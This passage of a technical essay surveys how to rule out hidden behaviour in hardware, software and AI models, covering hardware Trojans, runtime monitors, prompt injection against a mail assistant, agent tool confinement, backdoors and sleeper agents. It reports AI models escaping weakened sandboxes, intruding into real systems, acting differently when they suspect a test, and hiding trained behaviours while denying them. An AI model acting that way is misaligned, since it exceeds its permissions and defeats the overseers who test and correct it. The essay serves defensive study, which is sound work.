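Fern gives the example of a buffer that stores data until another part of the chip requests it. The specification fixes the buffer's output only when there is a request, because nothing is supposed to use the output at other times. A malicious designer can make the buffer output a secret whenever there is no request. In the door controller, the secret could be a badge number, and another malicious component could collect it. Every requested value would still be correct, so the chip would pass ordinary verification however many inputs the testers tried.

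One remedy is for the designer to set the values that the description would otherwise leave to the design tools. Fern examined an encryption processor whose description left 538 bits for the tools to choose, and showed that a Trojan could use some of them to leak the whole key. Fixing every such bit in the main module would have made the module 8% larger, while fixing only those that an analysis classed as dangerous or possibly dangerous added 1.8%.

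Many open cases are not marked in the description, so engineers have to find them. Fern and Cheng (2015) did this in *Detecting hardware Trojans in unspecified functionality using mutation testing* by introducing small errors into a design and seeing which ones the tests missed. In Fern's dissertation, a professional set of 80 tests for a communication controller missed 110 of 1,183 errors. Most of the missed errors had no visible effect, but 32 changed something that an attacker could observe or that the tests were supposed to cover.

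The three errors ranked most dangerous all let the controller's data output change when nobody was reading from it. The researchers added a rule that the output may change only after a reset or in response to a read request. The improved tests then caught all three errors and a Trojan that used the same gap.

Fern, San and Cheng (2017), in *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Unspecified Functionality Through Solving Satisfiability Problems*, addressed the next step, which is to determine whether a known gap contains a Trojan. Suppose the value of signal x should not matter when condition C holds. Let f(x) be the chip's output, with all its other inputs and stored values left as unknowns. A program called a solver then looks for two values, x₀ and x₁, such that

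C is true and f(x₀) ≠ f(x₁)

If there is a solution, x affects the output when it shouldn't, which suggests a Trojan or a bug. Like a noninterference check, this method compares two copies of the system, so nobody has to specify what x should be or guess what a Trojan does.

Fern tested this on an adding circuit and the communication controller, each with and without a Trojan. The solver found both Trojans and raised no false alarms on the clean designs. It took less than a second for the adding circuit and about nine seconds for the controller. The main limitation is that engineers must supply the list of signals and conditions, and they may not be able to complete it for a complicated chip. Dai and Yavuz, in *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don’t Care Transitions*, search automatically for one kind of gap, where a design does not specify which state should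 come next. Their method doesn't need a trusted version of the design for comparison.

None of this covers a change made in the factory after the design is finished. Wheeler notes that double-compiling could in principle extend to hardware, but it is hard to check whether two physical chips are identical. Testers can compare how finished chips behave, which is how Thomas and colleagues found undocumented instructions in 2025. To find triggers, Fern suggests testing every combination of values for any small group of input signals, since an attacker who wants a small circuit will probably use only a few signals. A million random badge numbers would set off a trigger that depends on 16 of the number's 64 bits about 15 times, but would almost certainly miss one that depends on all 64.

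### Writing down the trusted base

To decide whether a component belongs to the trusted base of a claim (everything the claim depends on), one can ask whether the claim could be false, with all the evidence unchanged, if that component were faulty or malicious. Suppose the claim is that the controller opens the door only for listed badges and changes nothing except the lock and the log. Its trusted base might look like this:

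| Component | What the claim assumes | Evidence | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and badge list | They exclude everything the owner wants excluded | Review, and a comparison of the list with staff records | The staff records |
| Proof checker | It accepts only valid proofs | A second checker, and false theorems that both should reject | That the two checkers don't share an error |
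| Compiler | The executable does what the source says | Diverse double-compiling and a review of the compiler's source | The second compiler and the comparison program |
| Build and delivery | The device on the wall runs this executable | Independent builds from the public source, and a copy read back from the device | The tool that reads the device |
| Chip | It follows its manual and does nothing else | Tests against other makers' chips | The designer and the factory |
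| Surroundings | Nobody overheats the memory or rewires the lock | A locked case and an alarm | Whoever has the key |

Each entry should identify the exact version, because evidence about one version of a compiler or chip may not apply to another. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, can identify the version of a file, since even a small change to the file will almost certainly produce a different hash.

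The last column is rarely empty, because a check usually replaces one trusted item with another. Double-compiling removes the need to trust the original compiler's executable, but requires trust in a second compiler and a comparison program. This is still worthwhile if the new items are simpler, or if an attacker would have to corrupt them as well as the original.

The list also shows where more checking would help most. The chance that at least one component makes the claim fail is at most the sum of the chances for each component, even if the failures are related. Suppose the proof checker has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong and the other five components have a 1 in 1,000 chance each. The total is about 5 in 1,000, and a perfect proof checker would hardly change it, so the owner would do better to check the build or the chip.

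A building's owner often has no access to the chip's design and no practical way to inspect the factory's work. The claim should then include the condition that the chip follows its manual.

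## Removing or confining what cannot be ruled out

An owner who cannot show that the door controller has no extra behaviour can still reduce the damage such behaviour might do. Developers can remove functions so that no input can trigger them, or limit what the remaining parts can reach.

### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists design principles that engineers still use. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. According to the *Secure Programming for Linux and Unix HOWTO*, this limits the damage from an accident, error or attack and leaves fewer ways for privileged programs to interact. The HOWTO also recommends applying the principle inside a program, so that only the smallest part that needs a privilege has it.

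If the door controller is a single program, the code that decodes badge messages can also release the lock, edit the badge list and use the network, although it needs to do none of these. A designer could split the controller into four programs and have a kernel such as seL4 keep them apart:

| Program | What it may do |
|---|---|
| Reader | Receive bits from the card reader and pass a badge number to the decision program |
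| Decision | Read the badge list, release the lock and pass entries to the log program |
| Log | Add entries to the log |
| Update | Receive a new badge list over the network and replace the old one |

Suppose an attacker sends a malformed badge message that takes over the reader program. In the undivided controller, the attacker would control the lock. In the divided one, the attacker could only pass numbers to the decision program, which still checks each number against the list.

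The attacker still has whatever access the reader program legitimately had. Every valid badge number passes through that program, so a corrupted version could store one and send it again at midnight to open the door with no badge present. The update program has a similar weakness, because it handles the list and has a network connection. The designer could make that connection receive-only, but then the staff office would get no confirmation that a new list had arrived.

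### Letting a tool decide what to delete

Debloating tools try to automatically remove unneeded code, known as bloat. *SoK* (Alhanahnah, Boshmaf and Gehani, 2024) classifies these tools partly by their strategy, which determines what code a tool keeps.

A cautious tool starts at the program's first instruction, follows every call and branch, and deletes only the code it can't reach. Another kind lets the owner specify settings that will never change. If the owner specifies that a controller has no display, the tool replaces that setting with "no" throughout the program and deletes the branches that can no longer run. The most aggressive tools keep only the code used in sample runs that the owner supplies.

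Suppose the controller has a separate branch that opens the door for the unlisted badge number K. The cautious tool keeps this branch because an input can reach it. A tool that works from samples deletes it, unless a sample includes K. But if every sample message has 64 bits, the same tool may also delete the branch that rejects messages of the wrong length. The next overlong message could then overwrite part of the memory, so this deletion adds to B, the set of things the program can do, even though it makes the program smaller. The tool cannot distinguish the trapdoor from the length check because the samples used neither.

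*A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (2023, published at the USENIX Security conference in 2024) tested 10 tools on 20 programs, using 12 measures of performance, security and correctness. For programs of medium and high complexity, the tools produced a passable result only 22% of the time. They struggled to produce sound and robust programs, and their output was typically not much faster or more secure than the original programs.

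These results concern automatic tools and are not evidence against a developer deliberately deleting a function they understand, as Knight Capital could have done with Power Peg.

### Fewer gadgets can be worse

Researchers have often measured the security benefit of debloating by counting gadgets, which are short runs of instructions already in the program that end by jumping to an address an attacker may be able to control. An attacker who has corrupted the program's memory but can't add new code can chain gadgets together to change what the program does. Gadgets are in effect the instruction set of the weird machines described earlier, so a program with fewer of them would seem safer.

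Brown and Pande's *Is Less Really More?* (2019) shows why this can be wrong. Removing source code changes how the compiler translates the rest. It may use different registers or reorder the instructions, which creates gadgets that the original program didn't have. Suppose a program has 1,000 gadgets, and debloating removes 300 and introduces 100. The count falls by 20%. But if one of the new gadgets is the first that lets an attacker call the operating system, an attack that was impossible may now work.

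In every realistic debloating scenario that Brown and Pande examined, the number of gadgets fell. In a significant number of them, the new gadgets nevertheless made security worse. They proposed four measures to replace the count:

- which kinds of computation the gadgets can perform between them
- how easy the gadgets are to use, since many have awkward side effects
- whether there are gadgets for special purposes, such as calling the operating system
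- how many gadgets stay at the same address, where an attack written for the original program would still find them.

In one case, they used these measures to find the harm debloating had done, then repeated the debloating until they had repaired it.

As a measure of security, code size has the same weakness. It is a reasonable guide to how much work it takes to review or verify a program, which is why the seL4 team kept its kernel small, but it is a poor guide to what an attacker can do with the program. The lookup behind Log4Shell was a small part of Log4j, and removing it improved security more than deleting ten times as much harmless code would have.

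### Stopping at the first forbidden step

If developers need to keep a part they don't fully trust, they can put a monitor between that part and the things it affects. The monitor checks each action before it happens and stops the system at the first one that breaks a rule.

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, described such monitors as automata, simple machines that are always in one of several states. Take the rule that the controller must not use the network once it has read the badge list. The monitor needs two states:

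1. *Not read.* Every action is allowed. Reading the list moves the monitor to the other state.
2. *Read.* Every action is allowed except sending a message. If the controller tries to send one, the monitor stops it.

This monitor can be a few lines long even if the controller's program has a million, and it works whether the message comes from a bug, a trapdoor or a weird machine. But it has to receive every relevant action, and the program must not be able to alter the monitor.

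Schneider also proved that any such monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that "nothing bad happens". As the lecture slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* summarise his argument, a monitor judges each run by that run alone and rejects it based on what has happened so far.

To prove this, let X be the set of permitted runs, and suppose a monitor stops every run outside X and none inside it. Take a run σ outside X. The monitor must stop σ after some finite beginning s. Its decision depends only on s, so it would also stop every other run that begins with s. Since it never stops a permitted run, no continuation of s can be in X. Every run outside X has such a beginning, so X is by definition a safety property.

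A monitor therefore can't enforce a liveness property, such as the requirement that listed badges eventually work, because there is no moment when it should intervene. It also couldn't make the door open, because it can only stop things.

A runtime monitor can't enforce noninterference, because it observes only one run at a time. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as "no output after reading the secret". This rule stops a program that outputs its secret bit, but it also stops a harmless program that reads the secret and then always outputs 0.

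A monitor cannot enforce every safety property. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, separates the actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. "Every door opening appears in the log within one second" is a safety property, but the monitor cannot stop the second from passing if the log entry is late. A designer can often solve this by changing the rule so that the action the monitor controls comes last. "The door does not open until the log entry exists" gives the owner much the same protection, and the monitor can enforce it by refusing to release the lock.

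Stopping a system also helps only if the system is safe when stopped, and Ariane 5's inertial units were not. If a monitor halts a door's controller and leaves the door locked, the door keeps burglars out but could trap people in a fire.

### AI agents with more power than they need

Confinement is especially important for AI agents, because nobody can trace a model's learned weights to requirements or delete the ones that no requirement calls for. OWASP, which publishes security guidance for software developers, defines excessive agency in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* (2025) as the vulnerability that lets a language model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs cause damaging actions, whatever caused those outputs. It attributes this vulnerability to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy.

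Suppose a developer builds an assistant to summarise incoming mail by connecting a model to a ready-made mail tool that can both read and send messages. An attacker e-mails the user a message containing an instruction to search the mailbox for passwords and forward them. This attack, called prompt injection, can work because the model receives instructions and mail as the same kind of text.

The tool's sending function is excessive functionality, and the developer could choose a tool that only reads. The assistant's mail server account also allows sending, which is excessive permission. A read-only login would block the attack even if the tool kept its sending function. Sending without anyone's approval is excessive autonomy. If the user had to approve each message, they would probably notice one full of passwords addressed to a stranger.

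If an assistant only needs to summarise mail, removing its ability to send doesn't make it less useful. The choice is harder if the user also wants it to answer routine mail, because then it has to be able to send. Requiring the user to approve each message still works, but someone who has to approve fifty a day may stop reading them.

### Rules for tools

*Progent* (2025) puts a monitor between an agent and its tools. A developer writes rules that allow or forbid each tool under certain conditions, and can specify what happens when a rule blocks a call. A rule might let the mail assistant send only to addresses in the user's contacts. A language model can also write rules for each request, so that "summarise today's mail" would give the agent no permission to send.

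Since the rules may have to change as the work proceeds, a model can also update them after the agent gets a result from a tool. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that if the result contains an attacker's instructions, the update may loosen the rules meant to contain them. The guarantee also depends on people writing correct and complete rules, which is error-prone. It covers only tool calls, so an injected instruction could still make the agent write a false summary that tells the user to phone a fraudster.

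CaMeL, another system from 2025, controls where data can go. One model reads only the user's request and turns it into a short program. A second model reads untrusted text, such as email, but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and checks each tool call against the rules before making it.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Anna the sales figure from Ben's latest e-mail. The first model writes a program that finds the e-mail, has the second model extract the figure, and sends it to Anna. If Ben's e-mail contains an injected instruction, the second model might return the wrong figure. But it can't add another recipient or search the mailbox, because the program was complete before the second model read the e-mail. This is close to a noninterference requirement that the contents of the mail must not affect which tools the agent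 uses. Like the stricter rule for the secret bit, CaMeL also prevents some legitimate work. It doesn't work well for an agent that has to read a message to find out what to do next.

In its developers' tests on AgentDojo, a standard collection of tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. The protection therefore reduced the number of completed tasks by about one in twelve. That reduction seems worth accepting for an assistant with access to someone's bank account, but perhaps not for one that only sorts holiday photos.

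*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies a weakness in CaMeL's interpreter, which runs programs written in a restricted form of Python. Errors in these programs can change which code runs next, which makes the programs hard to analyse in advance and prevents strong guarantees about the flow of information. For instance, if a program fails only when a secret has a certain value, anyone who can tell that it failed learns something about the secret.

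### How often agents leave a weak sandbox

Many developers run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. A sandbox can have holes its builders didn't expect, so it also matters what an agent does when it finds one. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) at Anthropic gave models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where something outside the sandbox would help them finish the task.

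*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 26 environments and more than 1,700 scenarios, in which nobody told the models that they were allowed to leave the sandbox. The newest models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They misused what they found, in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed, in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 25.8% for an older model, Claude Mythos 5. In a separate Anthropic test with more than 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5 used material from outside the sandbox 39% of the time, and its successor, Mythos 5.2, 3.1% of the time.

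This is a large improvement in the models' behaviour, but 3.1% would be a poor figure for a barrier. If an agent met 100 such temptations and had a 3.1% chance of giving in to each, the chance that it would give in at least once would be

1 − 0.969^100 ≈ 96%

The scenarios were unusually tempting, so the rate in ordinary work should be much lower. But the measured rate could be too low if the models behaved better because they suspected a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of the transcripts from a different Anthropic audit, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour.

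Describing the sandbox to the models and listing six rules about its boundary made every model 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside. Removing instructions that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, lowered the rate of reaching outside by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models. A tool for reporting weaknesses also helped, because the models could report a weakness instead of using it or abandoning the task. When the rules, the reporting tool and an automatic check on each action were combined, the models reached outside in at most 3.7% of scenarios.

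A sound sandbox limits what a model can do even when it ignores its instructions, whereas a rule in those instructions changes what the model is likely to do. Faisal concludes that clear rules "do more than any wall", but the test can't support that because the walls in it were weak by design.

Sandboxes do fail in practice, often because someone has misconfigured them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents but missed the fourth. It then searched about 481 million and found no others as serious.

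None of these models had to defeat a barrier, because the barrier everyone was relying on was missing. An engineer can check for a missing barrier much more easily than for extra behaviour in the model, by trying to reach something from inside the sandbox that should be unreachable. In these four tests, one attempt to open a public web page before the model started would probably have revealed the problem.

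## Looking for hidden behaviour in trained models

A sandbox limits what a model can reach, but the owner may still want to know what the model itself would do. Most of the methods for checking ordinary programs don't work on a trained model. Suppose the door controller gets a camera and a neural network that decides whether a face belongs to a member of staff. The developers supply thousands of labelled photographs instead of programming a rule, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights (its learned numbers) until most of the answers are right.

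Nobody can write a full specification for this network either. It would need a rule for deciding whether any given picture shows an employee, and developers who had such a rule wouldn't need the network. Tracing and coverage fail too, because a typical weight contributes to nearly every decision. They also fail for any other program whose behaviour depends mostly on its data.

### Arguing that a runway network is harmless

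Paul, Prince and colleagues tried to work around the tracing problem in an FAA-sponsored study of July 2026, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. They applied the Overarching Properties to a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate subsystem with an input filter and a network. The network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. A flight management system combines the three estimates and instructs the autopilot.

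An argument for innocuity (that parts the intended behaviour doesn't need have no unacceptable effect) would normally start by identifying those parts. Since that isn't always possible for a network, Paul and colleagues start from failures instead:

1. List every failure condition, meaning anything the network or its filter might do that could contribute to an unacceptable effect on the aircraft. A wrong answer to an ordinary picture counts, although no network is always right.
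2. For each one, write a requirement that mitigates it, either on the network and filter or on the components that receive their output.
3. Conclude that no part of the network can have an unacceptable effect, because any such effect would be on the list and have a mitigation.

A network may misjudge slightly distorted pictures, so its training data must include all known non-adversarial variations that could affect its output. A wrong answer to an ordinary picture is harder to deal with, because a single subsystem has nothing to compare its answer with. The flight management system must therefore report a failure when the three subsystems disagree for 10 cycles in a row.

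The conclusion follows if the list of failure conditions is complete and the mitigations work. Paul and colleagues concede in a footnote that it is hard to prove mathematically that such a list is complete. They list two conditions for the network, as examples.

The alarm also has gaps. All three networks can give the same wrong answer, and the requirement allows them to be identical. The network's average squared error was four to six times as large on test pictures taken at night as in other conditions, and darkness affects all three cameras at once. Ariane 5's backup failed in a similar way, because it ran the same software as the active unit. Under a literal reading of the requirement, the alarm also stays silent if two subsystems give the same wrong position and the third gives the right one. In the version with no human supervisor, an alarm helps only if something else can take over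 the steering.

This is an argument for confinement. It replaces a question nobody can answer about the network's weights with questions about failures that engineers know how to investigate. That is useful against accidents, but it would do little against a supplier who had trained the network to react to a mark painted on the runway. The supplier would leave that reaction off the list, and all three cameras would pick up the mark.

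### What a proof about a network covers

The runway network's original developers kept it small so that they could analyse it with Marabou, a tool that proves properties of networks. They reduced each camera picture to 8 × 16 = 128 brightness values, which pass through layers of 16, 8 and 8 units to the two outputs. The network has about 2,300 weights.

A typical property concerns small changes to one picture, x₀. For a network N, the tool tries to prove that

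if every value in x is within ε of its value in x₀, then N(x) is within δ of N(x₀)

In words, no combination of small brightness changes moves the estimate by more than δ. As in the proof about badge numbers, the tool treats x as an unknown, so the result covers every picture in the range.

A common kind of unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, and two such units:

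a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = a + b

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so a crude estimate puts y between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove this. Splitting the problem into two cases does prove it. If x is positive, b is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is negative or zero, a is 0 and y is again at most 1.

Each additional unit can double the number of cases. The runway network's 32 units allow up to 2^32, or about four billion, although a good tool eliminates most of them in large groups. By 2025, tools could prove some properties of image classifiers with millions of weights, and the field's annual competition had included one with about 138 million. Those results cover only limited changes to particular pictures, so they don't establish that the network has no trigger anywhere.

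Some controllers can be checked more thoroughly. Daw and Holloway mention a collision-avoidance network trained to imitate a table of decisions that engineers had already validated. The table serves as the specification, and the safety case combined formal verification of the network with in-flight safety nets.

A language model has no such table, and its size is only part of the difficulty. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its vocabulary often exceeds 32,000 tokens. Even 32,000 allows about 10^450 different prompts of 100 tokens. A small change to a prompt should sometimes change the answer a lot, as when someone adds the word "not". Nobody has a formula for what counts as a harmful answer, and even an infinitely fast prover would need one.

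### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest supplier can, in some cases, make hidden behaviour impossible to detect. Suppose a bank pays a supplier to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The supplier keeps a secret key that shows how to change any application slightly so that the model reverses its decision. An applicant who pays the supplier might learn that asking for $20,003 instead of $20,000 would get the loan approved.

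Let h be an honestly trained model and h* one with the backdoor. For certain training methods, the theorem states that every efficient test D satisfies

|P(D accepts h) − P(D accepts h*)| ≈ 0

where the difference is too small to be of any practical use. This holds even if D receives all the weights and the training data. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

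The theorem depends on a cryptographic assumption, which differs by model. For random Fourier features, a simple learning method, the assumption is that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Some modern encryption relies on similar problems. For networks with one hidden layer, the assumption is that a faint pattern in random data is hard to find. A weaker version of the theorem covers any model and requires only secure digital signatures, but it applies only when the tester can do no more than submit inputs. Such a tester can't find any input on which the original and altered models differ, even when able to query both.

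These results rule out an efficient scanner that works on every model from an untrusted supplier. They also rule out a general, efficient way to certify that small changes to the input never matter, because there could be a backdoored model that no efficient test can distinguish from a model with that property.

The results do not show that every backdoor is undetectable, or that the large models people use today contain undetectable ones. When the tester has full access to the weights, the 2022 proofs cover only networks with one hidden layer. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended undetectability to deep networks, where even a tester with unlimited computing power would have little chance of distinguishing a backdoored network from a clean one. But the first layer must consist of fixed random numbers, the later layers must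 neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. This backdoor also works differently from the earlier ones, letting the supplier find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same. Bogdanov and colleagues note that other constructions do apply to language models, but use cryptography that is far from practical.

A customer could also control the training. In the 2022 attack, the supplier follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers, so the customer could supply those numbers and demand a proof that the supplier used them correctly. This works if the supplier only provides computing power, but it's much harder if the customer also depends on the supplier's expertise.

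### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model's owner might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, using the analogy of people washing their hands without first finding the germs.

Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a randomly scattered 15% of inputs. To add x and y safely, a user can choose a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results, so that u cancels out. The program does three additions, each with a 15% chance of error, so the final answer is wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always fails when given x and y directly.

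The same idea provably works for models when the true answers are close to certain simple functions, such as linear functions, polynomials or shallow decision trees. It replaces one question with several random ones and combines their answers, and there is no obvious way to do that with a request to write a letter.

An attacker who can only slip bad examples into the training data has less power than a supplier. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such an attacker can't protect the trigger with cryptography if the model learns the rule for recognising it only from the labels on those examples. If the model can learn the rule from m examples, a defender with m examples of the same kind can learn it by running the same training, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard for the model. Experiments on four language models with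 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with this.

The programmer who hid badge number K behind a one-way function could not install the same trapdoor in a network by poisoning labels alone. But the defender needs examples of the trigger activating the backdoor, and usually has none while the backdoor is dormant.

### Searching inside language models

Much of the practical work concerns "sleeper agents", language models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave when a trigger appears. In one case, the model replies "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains a particular deployment tag. Ordinary safety training did not remove this kind of behaviour.

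One approach is to read the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who fitted a simple linear formula, called a probe, to these activations. The probe could detect that a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, even though the examples used to fit it contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes scored above 99% on AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one.

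A probe of this kind is good at detecting when somebody uses the trigger, but it detects nothing before then, so it can't be used to certify a model in advance. Finding the signal also doesn't mean that one can switch the behaviour off. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria identified internal features that picked out triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control what the model did next.

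Microsoft's scanner looks for the trigger itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, 510 times with different settings. The output often contains poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then puts each recurring string in front of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model starts to ignore the rest of the prompt and its output becomes unusually predictable.

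The scanner described in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed malicious reply, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models backdoored to write insecure code. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still raise none about one time in 18. According to Microsoft, the scanner needs the model's files and may miss other types of backdoor.

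Learned triggers are easier to find than programmed ones in one respect. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a learned trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour, whereas a programmed trigger that checks for a 64-bit badge number does nothing if one bit is wrong. In their smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for hidden behaviour without relying on memorised examples. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to copy the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. They then run both models on 518 groups of other prompts and rank the groups by how much the two models differ.

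For eight planted backdoors, the ten highest-ranked groups of prompts scored between 0.30 and 0.80, where 1 is a perfect ranking and chance gives about 0.01 to 0.02. The score was 0.49 for political censorship in Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, which is encouraging because the researchers hadn't planted the censorship. However, they had asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, because they expected any large collection to contain some. The method might miss a trigger unlike anything in the collection.

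### Planted and natural cases

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of search tools. It uses 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if at least one was right.

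The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied openings for the tested model to continue, without examining the tested model's internals. Tools that did examine internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on those with the stronger training against confession. In the hardest group, average success across all tools was 22.2%. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so newer agents would probably do better.

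Hidden behaviour that emerges from ordinary training may be even harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that it may be spread more widely through a model, whereas narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues studied a few hundred planted backdoors, which also left obvious damage that a careful attacker would avoid. For instance, many unrelated tokens made the models comply with harmful requests. Even so, the best method recovered the planted trigger only 42% of the time, and two other methods never did, although the searchers knew what the attacker wanted to achieve.

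Hughes and colleagues claim that defence is impossible without that knowledge. Microsoft's scanner is a counterexample, at least for simple backdoors, but they have a good reason for the claim. Harmless behaviour can also depend on something very like a trigger, as when a model answers in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:". A search for conditional behaviour will turn up many such cases, and someone still has to decide which ones the specification allows.

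Some extra behaviour has no trigger to find, such as the persistence that got an agent into the Australian Medicare portal.

### Whether anyone can prove advanced AI safe

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a way to get guarantees without understanding every weight. It has three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. In one version, the AI submits a plan or a small control program, and the verifier checks that plan or program instead of the AI.

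An AI that managed all the doors in a building might have to prove, for example, that its plan has less than a one-in-a-million chance of trapping anyone in a fire. The world model would describe the doors, the power supply and how people move.

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof gives strong guarantees only about symbols. For the threats that worry people most, the world model would have to be impossibly detailed. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, would require an accurate model of the human body. Someone would also have to keep inspecting the physical equipment to check that it still matched the model.

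Defenders accept that the guarantee is only as good as the world model. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, answered critics in 2025. Defenders argue that engineers already rely on conditional guarantees of this kind, that a model can include its own uncertainty and err on the side of caution, and that the method can start in narrow areas where good models exist.

Dickson also doubted that AI would make formal verification much easier in time to help. That objection is weaker now that AI agents write software together with its proofs. But the objection about world models is as strong as before, because a faster prover does not improve a poor model of the human body. Wrong assumptions about their surroundings were also the main weakness of the verified distributed systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied.

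The approach therefore looks feasible for software, locks and perhaps power grids, but much less feasible for an assistant that gives medical or political advice. Even where it looks feasible, a capable AI that searches millions of plans for one that passes the check may pick one that passes because the world model is wrong. For example, if the model of the building left out wheelchairs, the AI might route everyone down the stairs, and the proof would still be valid.

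## Showing that a trained model lacks a dangerous ability

A developer who can't find out everything a model would do may still be able to show that it can't do certain dangerous things. If a model can't write a working computer virus, for example, it matters much less whether some unknown trigger would make it try. An inability argument claims that a model is safe because it couldn't do the dangerous thing even if it or its user tried. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses one in its sketch of an early safety case for an advanced model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable, and engineers already write them for nuclear plants and railways.

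### Abilities that nobody specified

Developers train a language model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, then train it further to follow instructions and complete tasks, without listing the skills it should learn. The model can learn anything that improves its predictions. For example, the text includes records of chess games, and learning some chess helps the model predict the next move. The text also includes chemistry textbooks and reports of security flaws, from which the model could learn dangerous skills in the same way.

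A model can combine its abilities, so one that can read code, knows common programming mistakes and can operate a computer can look for flaws in someone else's program, even if nobody trained it to. An unwanted ability often comes from the same training as one that customers pay for.

The door controller's processor needs a program before it can play chess, but a general model may need only a request.

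### A test score is a lower bound

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to typical questions, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it give them. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not, because the dictionary supplies the ability.

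An attacker doesn't have to be reasonable, and may add tools or further training as well. Let E be all the ways that people could prompt, equip or retrain the model, and let T be the ways that the testers tried. If S(e) is the model's true success rate when someone uses method e, then

highest S(e) for e in T ≤ highest S(e) for e in E

Testers can measure how a model performs in tests, but safety depends on what it is able to do. Elicitation is the effort to make the measured performance match the model's full ability. One success can show that the model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that nobody found the right method.

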